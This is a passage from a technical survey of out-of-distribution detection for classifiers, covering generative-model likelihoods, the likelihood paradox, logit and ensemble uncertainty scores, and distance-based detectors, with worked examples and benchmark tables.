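The first term is the log density of the latent vector. The second, the volume term, measures how strongly f stretches the space around x. For a single number x with f(x) = 2x − 6, an input of 3.5 becomes z = 1, and the log density of the input is −1.42 + 0.69 = −0.73. Glow, a flow used in many of these experiments, consists of layers that copy half of the numbers and use them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. These layers are easy to invert, as their determinants are to compute. A continuous normalizing flow instead moves each point along a smooth path that follows a learned velocity field, and an integral along the path replaces the determinant.

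A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise of strength σ to each image, and the network D_σ learns to estimate the clean image. The network does not output a density, so detectors often use its error as a substitute:

s(x) = average over σ and ε of w(σ) ‖x − D_σ(x + σε)‖²

Here ε is standard normal noise and w(σ) is a weight for each noise level. With suitable weights, this error is an upper bound on −log p(x), apart from a constant. Intuitively, a network trained to restore ID images should restore unfamiliar ones less well.

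For any of these models, the detector's score is s(x) = −log p(x) or its substitute, and the designer sets the threshold on held-out ID images as before. Researchers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where a lower number means a more probable image.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the base-2 log density was therefore about 3,300 higher on average for the SVHN images. A detector that flags low-density inputs would flag CIFAR-10 images before SVHN images.

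The same thing happened with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. It also happened with other pairs of datasets, such as when a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout, and averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

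Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing the mean and variance of the pixels. Suppose the ID distribution p and the OOD distribution q have the same mean x₀ and covariance matrices Σ_p and Σ_q. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log density at x₀, then approximately

average log p(x) under q − average log p(x) under p ≈ ½ trace(H(Σ_q − Σ_p))

When the log density curves downwards from x₀ in every direction, a distribution q centred near x₀ has a higher average likelihood if its variance is smaller. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. For a version of Glow with a constant volume term, the approximation therefore gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters are. In a test of this explanation, moving pixel values closer to mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihood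 of both datasets.

The paradox also arises with an exact density. Take a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, for which

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ½‖x‖²

The squared length ‖x‖² of an ID point is the sum of 1,000 squared components that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If the OOD points have half the standard deviation in every component, their squared lengths are close to 250, with a standard deviation of about 11, and their log density under the ID distribution is about 375 higher. A rule that flags low-density points therefore misses all of them. A threshold at a squared length of 400 would separate the groups almost perfectly, because 400 is more than 13 standard deviations from the average of either group.

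This is the same fault as in the light meter that halves its readings, but each input is now a vector of 1,000 independent readings instead of a single reading. The best test found only 10% of the faulty single readings, but it finds practically all of the faulty vectors, because 1,000 readings together show a change in spread that one reading can't. The low-density rule does worse on vectors than on single readings, because it tests for the wrong change.

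Density is highest at the origin, where the log density is about 500 higher than at a typical ID point, but samples almost never fall near it. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the region around the origin has too little volume to contain much probability. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell with a radius of about √1000, or 31.6. The image counterpart of the origin is a constant image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that constant images had the highest likelihood of any they tested, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

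Researchers disagree about how far this geometry explains the results on photographs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame errors in the models. They argue that if no CIFAR-10 image could be a house number, an exact density would be zero on house numbers. Others argue that simple local features, such as smooth patches, dominate the likelihood and occur in both datasets. The normal distribution example proves that the paradox can arise without model error, but not that it did so with CIFAR-10. If model error is the cause, better models should eventually remove the paradox, but they had not done so by 2026. That year, in *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk trained a modern continuous flow on CIFAR-10. The low-likelihood rule had an AUROC of 10.5% for detecting SVHN, far below chance, and the 150 images with the lowest likelihoods were all CIFAR-10 photographs.

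### Three repairs and the events they presuppose

The simplest repair is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* applies this to a batch of M inputs:

s(x₁, …, x_M) = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, the designer draws many random batches of M held-out ID inputs and takes, for example, the 99th percentile of their scores. In the 1,000-dimensional example, about 95% of single ID points score below 44, while points drawn from the distribution with half the standard deviation score about 375.

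In the original 2019 experiments, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches when it used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on about 1% of ID batches. Results depended heavily on the type of model. With a variational autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged 99% of two-image batches of letters in unusual typefaces. With PixelCNN trained on the same pictures, it flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters, because PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly.

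The typicality test relies on an event shifting the likelihoods of many inputs in the same direction, as a sensor fault or a change of source can. Testing inputs in batches suits such events because a camera that fails usually keeps failing. A single fox among a day's photographs of dogs would barely change the batch average, even if its own likelihood were unusual.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) addresses a different event. One of its motivating problems is the identification of bacteria from DNA, where a classifier knows only some species and an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unknown ones. The method assumes that each input consists of a background part x_B and a content part x_S, which are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). The designer randomly alters the training data enough to destroy the content but keep the background statistics,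 and trains a second model, p_bg, on the result. With the sign convention used here, the score is

s(x) = log p_bg(x) − log p(x)

If the ordinary model and the background model give the background the same density, it cancels, and the score depends only on the content. Suppose the ordinary model gives a photograph of a dog in a garden a log density of −6,000 for the background and −900 for the dog, and a photograph of a fox against a plain wall −4,000 and −1,100. The fox photograph then has the higher total, −5,100 against −6,900. If the background model gives either animal −1,000, subtracting the ordinary model's log density from the background model's gives a score of −100 for the dog and +100 for the fox, which correctly ranks the fox as more unusual.

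This repair assumes that the unknown event is a new class against a familiar kind of background. It is a poor choice for detecting a smeared lens or a change of setting, because the score cancels the statistics that change. It also depends on how the designer alters the training data, because the alteration determines what counts as content. Zhang and Wischik suggest defining the semantics of the in-distribution data as the features absent from the second distribution. They describe a related method in which the second model receives only small patches of an image, so that local texture cancels and larger structure remains.

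*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) starts from the observation that simple images tend to have high likelihoods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes one of its experiments, which began with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. The proposed correction compresses each image with a general-purpose program such as PNG and subtracts the compressed length L(x), in bits:

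s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The first term is the number of bits that an ideal code based on the generative model would use for the image, so the score is that number minus the number of bits PNG uses. Suppose the model's code uses 3.5 bits per dimension for an ID photograph and 2.4 for a house number, and PNG uses 6 and 4. The scores per dimension are then −2.5 and −1.6, and the house number's higher score correctly ranks it as more likely OOD.

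As Zhang and Wischik explain, the correction is a likelihood ratio in which the unknown events have a density proportional to 2^(−L(x)). It therefore assumes that, among all possible images, the unknown events are the ones that PNG compresses well. This assumption suits a covered lens or a source of plainer images. It suits a new class only if the generative model has learned regularities of the known classes that the new class lacks, so that the model's advantage over PNG shrinks. The advantage may shrink little if the known class is dogs and the new class is foxes, because images of both share most of the regularities of fur, grass and daylight.

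### Testing the latent vector

Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, runs a continuous flow backwards to turn an image into a latent vector, then tests whether the vector looks like random noise instead of using the image's likelihood. If the image is in-distribution and the flow is accurate, the vector's components should behave like thousands of independent draws from N(0, 1), so one image provides enough values for a statistical test.

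Testing whether a vector looks like random noise can catch outliers that a density check would miss. For example, in 1,000 dimensions, a vector with a first component of 31.6 and zeros everywhere else has a squared length of about 1,000, and so does a vector that alternates between +1 and −1. Both have typical density under a standard Gaussian, but neither looks like random noise.

SITN calculates two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the components, sorted from z₍₁₎ to z₍D₎, with the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

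A = −D − (1/D) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The first statistic is large if the vector's components have the wrong average, spread or shape. The second statistic, C, detects repeating patterns. It is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum (the strength of each frequency) divided by the spectrum's mean. C is about 1 for pure noise and about 32 for the alternating vector, because all of that vector's power lies at a single frequency. The program converts each statistic into the share of held-out ID images with an equal or lower value, and uses the larger share as the score.

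Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and compared the detectors on single images. They shrank the portraits to 32 × 32 pixels rather than enlarge the other images, because enlarging images blurs them and makes detection too easy. They cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CelebA fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when its developers switched from enlarging images to shrinking them. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of datasets.

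| Training data | OOD data | Low likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 88.4% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 7.7% | 98.6% |

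Both older repairs improve detection on the well-known pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN but worsen it on some other pairs. When the model is trained on house numbers (SVHN), the complexity correction lowers the AUROC by 25.1 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11.5 points for CelebA. When the model is trained on portraits and the OOD images are house numbers, the correction ranks nearly every pair of portrait and house number in the wrong order. A repair developed for one well-known failure therefore needs testing on the events the designer wants to detect.

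SITN is clearly the best of these detectors overall, but it sometimes flags ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds because the flow's network does not turn large patches of constant background into proper noise, even in ID images. The theory also applies to groups of images rather than to individual ones. The latent vectors as a group follow the standard normal distribution only if the images as a group follow the ID distribution, but a single OOD image may still produce an ordinary-looking vector. The portraits seem to do this fairly often when the flow is trained on CIFAR-10.

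Bomatter and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. Let α be the chosen false-alarm rate and n the number of ID images for calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

With α = 5%, δ = 5% and 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the formal guarantee limits the false alarm rate to about 20%. This limit is rather loose, although the measured rates were close to the chosen ones. The guarantee does not cover misses, because limiting those would require assumptions about the OOD inputs.

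### Telling kinds of event apart

An operator who receives an alarm may need to know whether to clean a lens or collect photographs of a new animal. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single score is often inadequate for this. It extends the earlier theorem about blind spots to show that, under mild conditions, for any single score there are two different OOD distributions that the score cannot distinguish from the ID data or from each other. In the paper's experiments with common detectors, the scores of different events also overlapped heavily, even when those scores were well separated from the ID scores.

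DISC uses a diffusion model to compute many numbers for an image instead of one. It adds noise to the image at several levels, uses the model to remove it, and compares the noisy and restored versions at each level. The comparisons measure differences in pixels, local structure, texture and frequency patterns, and include a network's estimate of how similar the two versions look. DISC combines the results into one long vector. For ordinary detection, it trains an isolation forest on the vectors of in-distribution images alone. This algorithm finds points that random splits quickly separate from the rest. To identify the kind of event, DISC trains a small classifier on labelled examples of each kind.

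With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the events were attacked images, mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. With ImageNet as ID data, the events were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and three variants of ImageNet. One comparison method combined the scores of all the standard detectors into a vector and trained the same kind of classifier on it.

| ID data and task | Best single detector other than DISC | All standard scores combined | DISC |
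|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, detection (AUROC) | 84.2% | Not applicable | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, naming the event (accuracy) | 52.9% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet, naming the event (accuracy) | 39.1% | 33.7% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC detects OOD inputs slightly less well than a distance-based detector, and it classifies events no better than the combined scores do, given the variation between runs. The evidence for using a diffusion model therefore comes from ImageNet, where the advantage is large and DISC also achieved an AUROC of 74.0%. The classifier needs examples of every event it has to identify, so its accuracy applies to events the designer has already specified and sampled. Jaziri and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes more computation than detectors that need only one pass through a network.

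### Better density models can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues found in 2025 that, among several generative models, the one with the highest likelihood on held-out ID images can be the wrong choice for OOD detection. In one experiment, they fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class, using a classifier's features instead of pixels. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrices with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The model fitted the ID data less and less well, but its OOD detection improved at every step.

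They also trained normalizing flows of different sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that assigned higher likelihoods to CelebA portraits were not consistently better detectors. In a third test, the Diffusion Transformer, a modern diffusion model, failed to detect OOD images when its training loss was used as the score.

These experiments show that held-out likelihood cannot replace a test on the specified events, because it measures only how well the model fits p. They do not imply that a poor model is generally preferable. Replacing the covariance matrices changes which directions in feature space count as unusual, and the new directions happened to suit the OOD data in that test.

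### Which events suit these detectors

These detectors are well suited to sensor corruption, provided the designer knows how the fault changes the likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 corruptions, at several severity levels, to CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the AUROC for some of these corruptions. DoSE is an earlier detector that flags unusual values of the likelihood and its two terms.

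| Corruption | Low likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Gaussian blur | 20% | 68% | 82% | 75% |
| Reduced contrast | 19% | 69% | 70% | 60% |
| Fog | 33% | 48% | 49% | 64% |
| JPEG compression | 45% | 44% | 65% | 97% |
| Average of all 19 | 59% | 69% | 78% | 85% |

Noise makes images more complex and lowers their likelihood, so a detector that flags low-likelihood images finds it perfectly. The same detector does much worse than chance on blur and reduced contrast, which make images simpler and raise their likelihood. A designer who expects only sensor noise can use this detector, which is the simplest, and one who expects only blur can flag high-likelihood images instead, which turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%. For a designer who expects both, a detector such as DoSE or SITN is a better starting point, although neither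 is best on every corruption.

Density estimation is also suited to detecting a changed background or source when the change alters the statistics of the whole image, as the SVHN results show. The evidence is weaker for sources that resemble the training data. A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns similar likelihoods to small portraits and to small photographs of animals and vehicles, and even SITN separated the two with an AUROC of only 67.1%.

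These detectors are poorly suited to finding a new class with familiar image statistics. In 2019, the typicality test was tried on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but have different class labels. It flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. This is consistent with the test's theory, which guarantees detection with large enough batches only if some typical OOD inputs lie outside the typical ID inputs. The background ratio is designed to detect new classes, but it assumes that content and background separate cleanly, which is hard to check for photographs. In the shelter example, the difference between a fox and a dog affects a small part of what determines the likelihood, and variation in grass, light and sharpness can easily outweigh it.

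Density detectors also have no information about labels or about the classifier's answers, so they suit shift detection better than error detection.

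## Detectors that use the model's uncertainty

An uncertainty-based detector uses the scores a classifier computes for each label instead of the input. It flags an input when no label scores clearly higher than the others, when all the logits are low, or when a second classifier trained for the same task gives a different answer. The first two checks add almost no computation, since the classifier has to run anyway. All three depend on the classifier being less certain about the unknown events, which it often isn't when they belong to a new class.

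### Four scores from one set of logits

Let z₁ to z_K be the logits for K labels and p₁ to p_K the softmax probabilities. The four most common scores, written so that a higher value means more likely OOD, are:

- maximum softmax probability (MSP): s(x) = 1 − max p_k
- entropy: s(x) = −Σ p_k ln p_k
- maximum logit: s(x) = −max z_k
- energy: s(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

MSP is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline from 2016. Entropy uses the whole distribution. Measured in nats, it is 0 when one label has all the probability and ln K when all K labels are equally probable. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. Its formula also has a temperature parameter, which is 1 here. The table gives the scores for the dog and the fox from the shelter example and for two other sets of logits.

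| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 1), the dog | 0.064 | 0.27 | −5 | −5.07 |
| (2.5, 3.5, 1), the fox | 0.310 | 0.77 | −3.5 | −3.87 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.00009 | 0.001 | −10 | −10.00 |
| (3, −7, −7) | 0.00009 | 0.001 | −3 | −3.00 |

All four scores rank the fox as more unusual than the dog. MSP and entropy each have the same value in the last two rows, because subtracting 7 from every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by e⁻⁷, which cancels. The energy rises by 7, so an energy detector can separate two inputs that have the same value on any score based on probabilities.

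The overall level of the logits can be informative because the last layer is linear. Suppose an image contains only weak traces of the patterns the network has learned, so that every feature has half its usual value. If the last layer has no constant terms, the logits halve too, for example from (10, −5, −5) to (5, −2.5, −2.5). The highest probability falls only from nearly 100% to 99.9%, while the energy rises from −10 to −5. Liu and colleagues report a similar contrast between two real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 test image a highest probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

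Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID inputs. For a given image, the training loss pushes the correct logit up and the others down by the same total amount, and the energy depends mostly on the largest logit. If the logits move from (0, 0, 0) to (6, −3, −3), the energy falls from −1.10 to −6.00. But the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so logits of (106, 97, 97) would have given the same loss. The overall level of the logits is a by-product of how networks usually train, so the energy is a reasonable heuristic for familiarity but not an estimate of log p(x).

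In the 2020 experiments, energy reduced the average FPR@95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0% over six OOD datasets. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, house numbers and textures. Later comparisons are also mixed. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on classifiers for small images. On near OOD data, energy and maximum logit performed best most consistently for convolutional networks, but no single family of scores was best for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

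### Ambiguous inputs and several known classes

Energy is a poor choice if the specified event is a picture of two known animals. Suppose a dog alone produces the logits (0, 5, 0) for cat, dog and rabbit, and a dog beside a cat produces (5, 5, 0). The entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.71 nats and the MSP score from 0.01 to 0.50, so both scores rate the second picture as much more unusual. The maximum logit does not change, and the energy falls from −5.01 to −5.70, so the picture with two animals looks more ordinary than the picture with one. In a real photograph the animals may also lower each other's logits, because each takes up less of the frame, so the energy might rise or fall.

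Entropy and MSP therefore suit events that leave the classifier undecided between classes it knows. Examples include pictures containing several known classes, a photograph too dark to tell a cat from a rabbit, and inputs near the boundary between two classes, where many misclassifications occur.

The same behaviour causes false alarms if the designer wants to find only new classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one of its 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues identified these photographs using human annotations and found that classifiers were much more uncertain about them than about other ID images. Logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the photographs come from the training distribution. For a designer whose specification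 lists several known classes in one input as an event, it is partly a success, since those photographs ought to score highly.

### Disagreement between models

When a single classifier gives cat and dog a probability of 50% each, the picture may be blurred, or the classifier may have been trained on too few examples to tell the two apart. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, and more training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, given the limited data.

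An ensemble can separate the two. The designer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights, runs every member on the input, and averages their probabilities. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty and the first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which measures how much the members disagree. The table shows three cases with two members and two labels, in nats.

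| First member | Second member | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the first two rows the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so a detector that uses total entropy gives both inputs the same score. Mutual information is higher for the first input, because each member gives a fairly high probability to a different label, whereas in the second row both members give the two labels roughly equal probability.

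Bayesian methods use the same formula but replace the handful of trained networks with a probability distribution over the network's parameters. The Laplace approximation, a version that needs little compute, trains a single network and places a normal distribution around its trained parameters. Samples from that distribution serve as the ensemble members.

Disagreement is most useful where the training data leave the answer open. Suppose two classifiers tell cats from dogs by body length alone. The cats in the training set are all between 40 and 50 cm long, and the dogs between 70 and 100 cm. One classifier switches from cat to dog at 55 cm and the other at 65 cm, and both fit the data equally well. In each classifier, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 0.5 for each centimetre past the switch. The first classifier then gives a 60 cm animal a 92% probability of being a dog, the second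 gives it 8%, and the mutual information is 0.42 nats.

A pony 200 cm long is much further from the training data, but both classifiers give it a practically 100% probability of being a dog, so the mutual information is almost zero. The energy also fails, because it keeps falling as the logits grow, so the pony looks more like a training example than any real dog does. Large networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can fail similarly. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites this kind of overconfidence when it warns that mutual information and related scores are not universally reliable OOD detectors.

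A designer can therefore use mutual information to detect events that fall between or beside the known classes, where training data is sparse, such as an unusual breed or a rare combination of pose and lighting. Some of these inputs will be in-distribution. If the training set has only three photographs of hairless cats, the ensemble members may well disagree about a fourth. This disagreement is a false alarm for a shift detector, but it is a useful warning that the predicted label may be wrong.

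Recent experiments support disagreement as a score for OOD data, at least on standard image benchmarks. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that mutual information was the best of several measures of epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection with ImageNet, Food101 and CIFAR-10 as the ID data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same for CIFAR-10 and suggests this is because some other measures are zero whenever the members predict the same label, even if one assigns it a much lower probability. Mutual information is still 0.06 nats when two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The paper also cautions that the result can depend on the kind of shift and the test setup.

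*probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, tested ResNet-50 classifiers with ImageNet as the ID data and found that deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network on OOD detection. Evidential models, which try to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network, were among the worst. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), an ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 had an average mutual information 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on CIFAR-100 test images. A designer cannot work out from this ratio alone how many events the detector would miss, because that depends on how much the scores for the two groups overlap.

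### Why a new class can get a confident label

Softmax divides all of its probability among the known labels, so it estimates how probable each label is assuming one of them is correct. It doesn't estimate the probability that none of them is. If a fox has the long muzzle that the shelter's classifier uses to rule out cats and the short ears that it uses to rule out rabbits, "dog" is the only label left and can receive a probability near 100%. An ensemble may not help, because every member learned from the same photographs and may rely on the same two features.

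Li and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and trucks. It labelled many photographs of dogs as trucks, and its confidence in them overlapped completely with its confidence in real trucks. Larger networks had similar trouble with striped patterns, one category of a texture collection. For ImageNet classifiers, every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried was close to chance at separating these patterns from ID images.

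To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet, from a small ResNet-18 to a very large vision transformer pre-trained on images from the internet. The OOD data were ImageNet-OOD, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and textures. Averaged over all networks and datasets, the FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for maximum logit, entropy and energy. The table shows the results for two of the networks.

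| OOD data | ResNet-50, MSP | ResNet-50, maximum logit | ConvNeXt V2-L, MSP | ConvNeXt V2-L, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| iNaturalist | 70.3% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% | 55.1% | 46.8% |

A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would miss 95% of the OOD images, so these scores contain information about new classes. But a miss rate of two thirds is far too high for most uses. The table also suggests that the level of the logits helps with textures, which look nothing like the training photographs, but hardly helps with new kinds of object or animal.

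Better networks improve these figures, but not always for reasons that would apply to other events. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for networks whose pre-training included ImageNet-21K. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from the supposedly unknown classes. Hybrid scores such as ViM, which add information from the features to the logits, did not bring a consistent gain.

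Li and colleagues found the same problem with text. They used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It classified 96.3% of ID sentence pairs from Multi-NLI correctly. The first OOD collection, SNLI, contains sentences based on image captions, and the four scores missed between 95.0% and 95.7% of its pairs, no better than random flagging. They missed between 82.6% and 88.4% of pairs in the second, QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia. These results are strong evidence that the scores detect shift poorly. They are weaker evidence about error detection, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and BART may have labelled many of the caption pairs correctly.

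### What happens to disagreement as the data grow

Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty as a principled solution. They argue that with unlimited ID data, the distribution over parameters shrinks to a point, so all ensemble members become the same model and stop disagreeing. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OOD.

They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier was a linear layer on top of features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with a Laplace approximation for the layer's parameters. As they added training data, the distribution over parameters narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary classifier with a single set of parameters. A designer would normally expect more data to improve a detector.

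Ensembles may still be useful with large datasets, even though the argument shows that the two quantities differ. A hundred times as much data typically reduces the spread of an estimated parameter about tenfold. If two members' probabilities for "dog" move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.48, their mutual information falls from 0.08 to 0.0008 nats. If it falls by the same factor for every input, the ranking of inputs stays the same, and the designer only has to lower the threshold. Detection gets worse when disagreement shrinks faster on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, or when the score also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which does not shrink and eventually makes up most of the score.

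The experiment also uses an unusually restricted model. ID data can determine every parameter of a linear layer on fixed features, and those parameters then fix its output for all other inputs. A full network is more flexible, and even unlimited ID data would not determine its outputs for inputs outside the support of that data. Separately trained ensemble members may therefore still disagree on those inputs. The results in *probly* suggest this, since ensembles still had a clear advantage on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. The objection is strongest for methods that put a distribution on only the last layer.

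### When the specified event is a model error

Much of this criticism matters less if the designer wants to find wrong answers, whatever their source. Uncertainty about the label is then the relevant quantity, and it is reasonable to flag an ambiguous ID photograph. Several recent studies have tested the scores on this task.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared how well different scores separated its 708 mistakes on 10,000 test images from its correct answers. The AUROC was 92.3% for both MSP and entropy and 82.2% for a simple distance in feature space. Combining all three gave 88.1%, worse than MSP alone. Gogulapati then used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5% with high statistical confidence. With entropy as the score, the detector accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05%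 of those were wrong. The roughly 1,520 images it rejected contained about three quarters of all the mistakes. The study used a single trained network and no shifted data, and the statistical guarantee applies only to new images from the same distribution.

Shin and Kim (2026) tested error detection under distribution shift in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They gave ImageNet classifiers pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, hard-to-classify natural photographs, and artistic renditions such as drawings. All of these show known classes, so each answer can be scored as right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on three networks. The last two rows are distance-based detectors.

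| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Maximum logit | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |

MSP is the best of the five on every network, and energy is well behind it. This may be because, as in the example of the dog beside the cat, energy reacts to the level of the logits and can fall when two labels compete, even though such competition often causes mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that probability-based scores were best for detecting misclassified ID images, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful earlier evaluations found that more elaborate scores rarely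 beat MSP and similar baselines at this task, although a benchmark on medical images under shift found that no score was best in every setting.

In selective prediction, where the model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough, ensembles help less than in OOD detection. *probly* tested this too, and the single network was not clearly worse than the ensembles. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* recommends choosing an uncertainty measure that matches the consequences of a wrong answer in the application, and it supports mutual information only for OOD detection.

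MSP still misses mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence. Shin and Kim point out that it reduces the features to one number. In ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves that number practically unchanged. They propose adding a second score that measures whether the parts of the features the classifier mostly ignores look typical of the predicted class. This raised the average AUROC from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4 and by less than 0.1 points on ViT-B/16. They acknowledge that the second score cannot find an input whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class, such as a fox that the shelter's network represents exactly like a dog. These tests contained only known classes, so good results in them are no evidence that MSP would find the fox.

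## Detectors that measure distance in learned features

A distance-based detector compares the features of an input with those of the training data and flags the input if they are far apart. It doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it can flag inputs that the classifier labels confidently, such as the 200 cm pony that both body-length classifiers called a dog. It can detect unknown events only if their features are unusual, which depends on the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into features.

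### Mahalanobis distance

Some features vary a lot among ordinary inputs and others hardly at all, so the same deviation can be routine in one feature and extraordinary in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing each squared deviation by the usual variance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a score for trained classifiers:

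1. Run the encoder on every training example and record its features h.
2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c of the features.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, by averaging (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training examples, each with the mean of its own class.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

s(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

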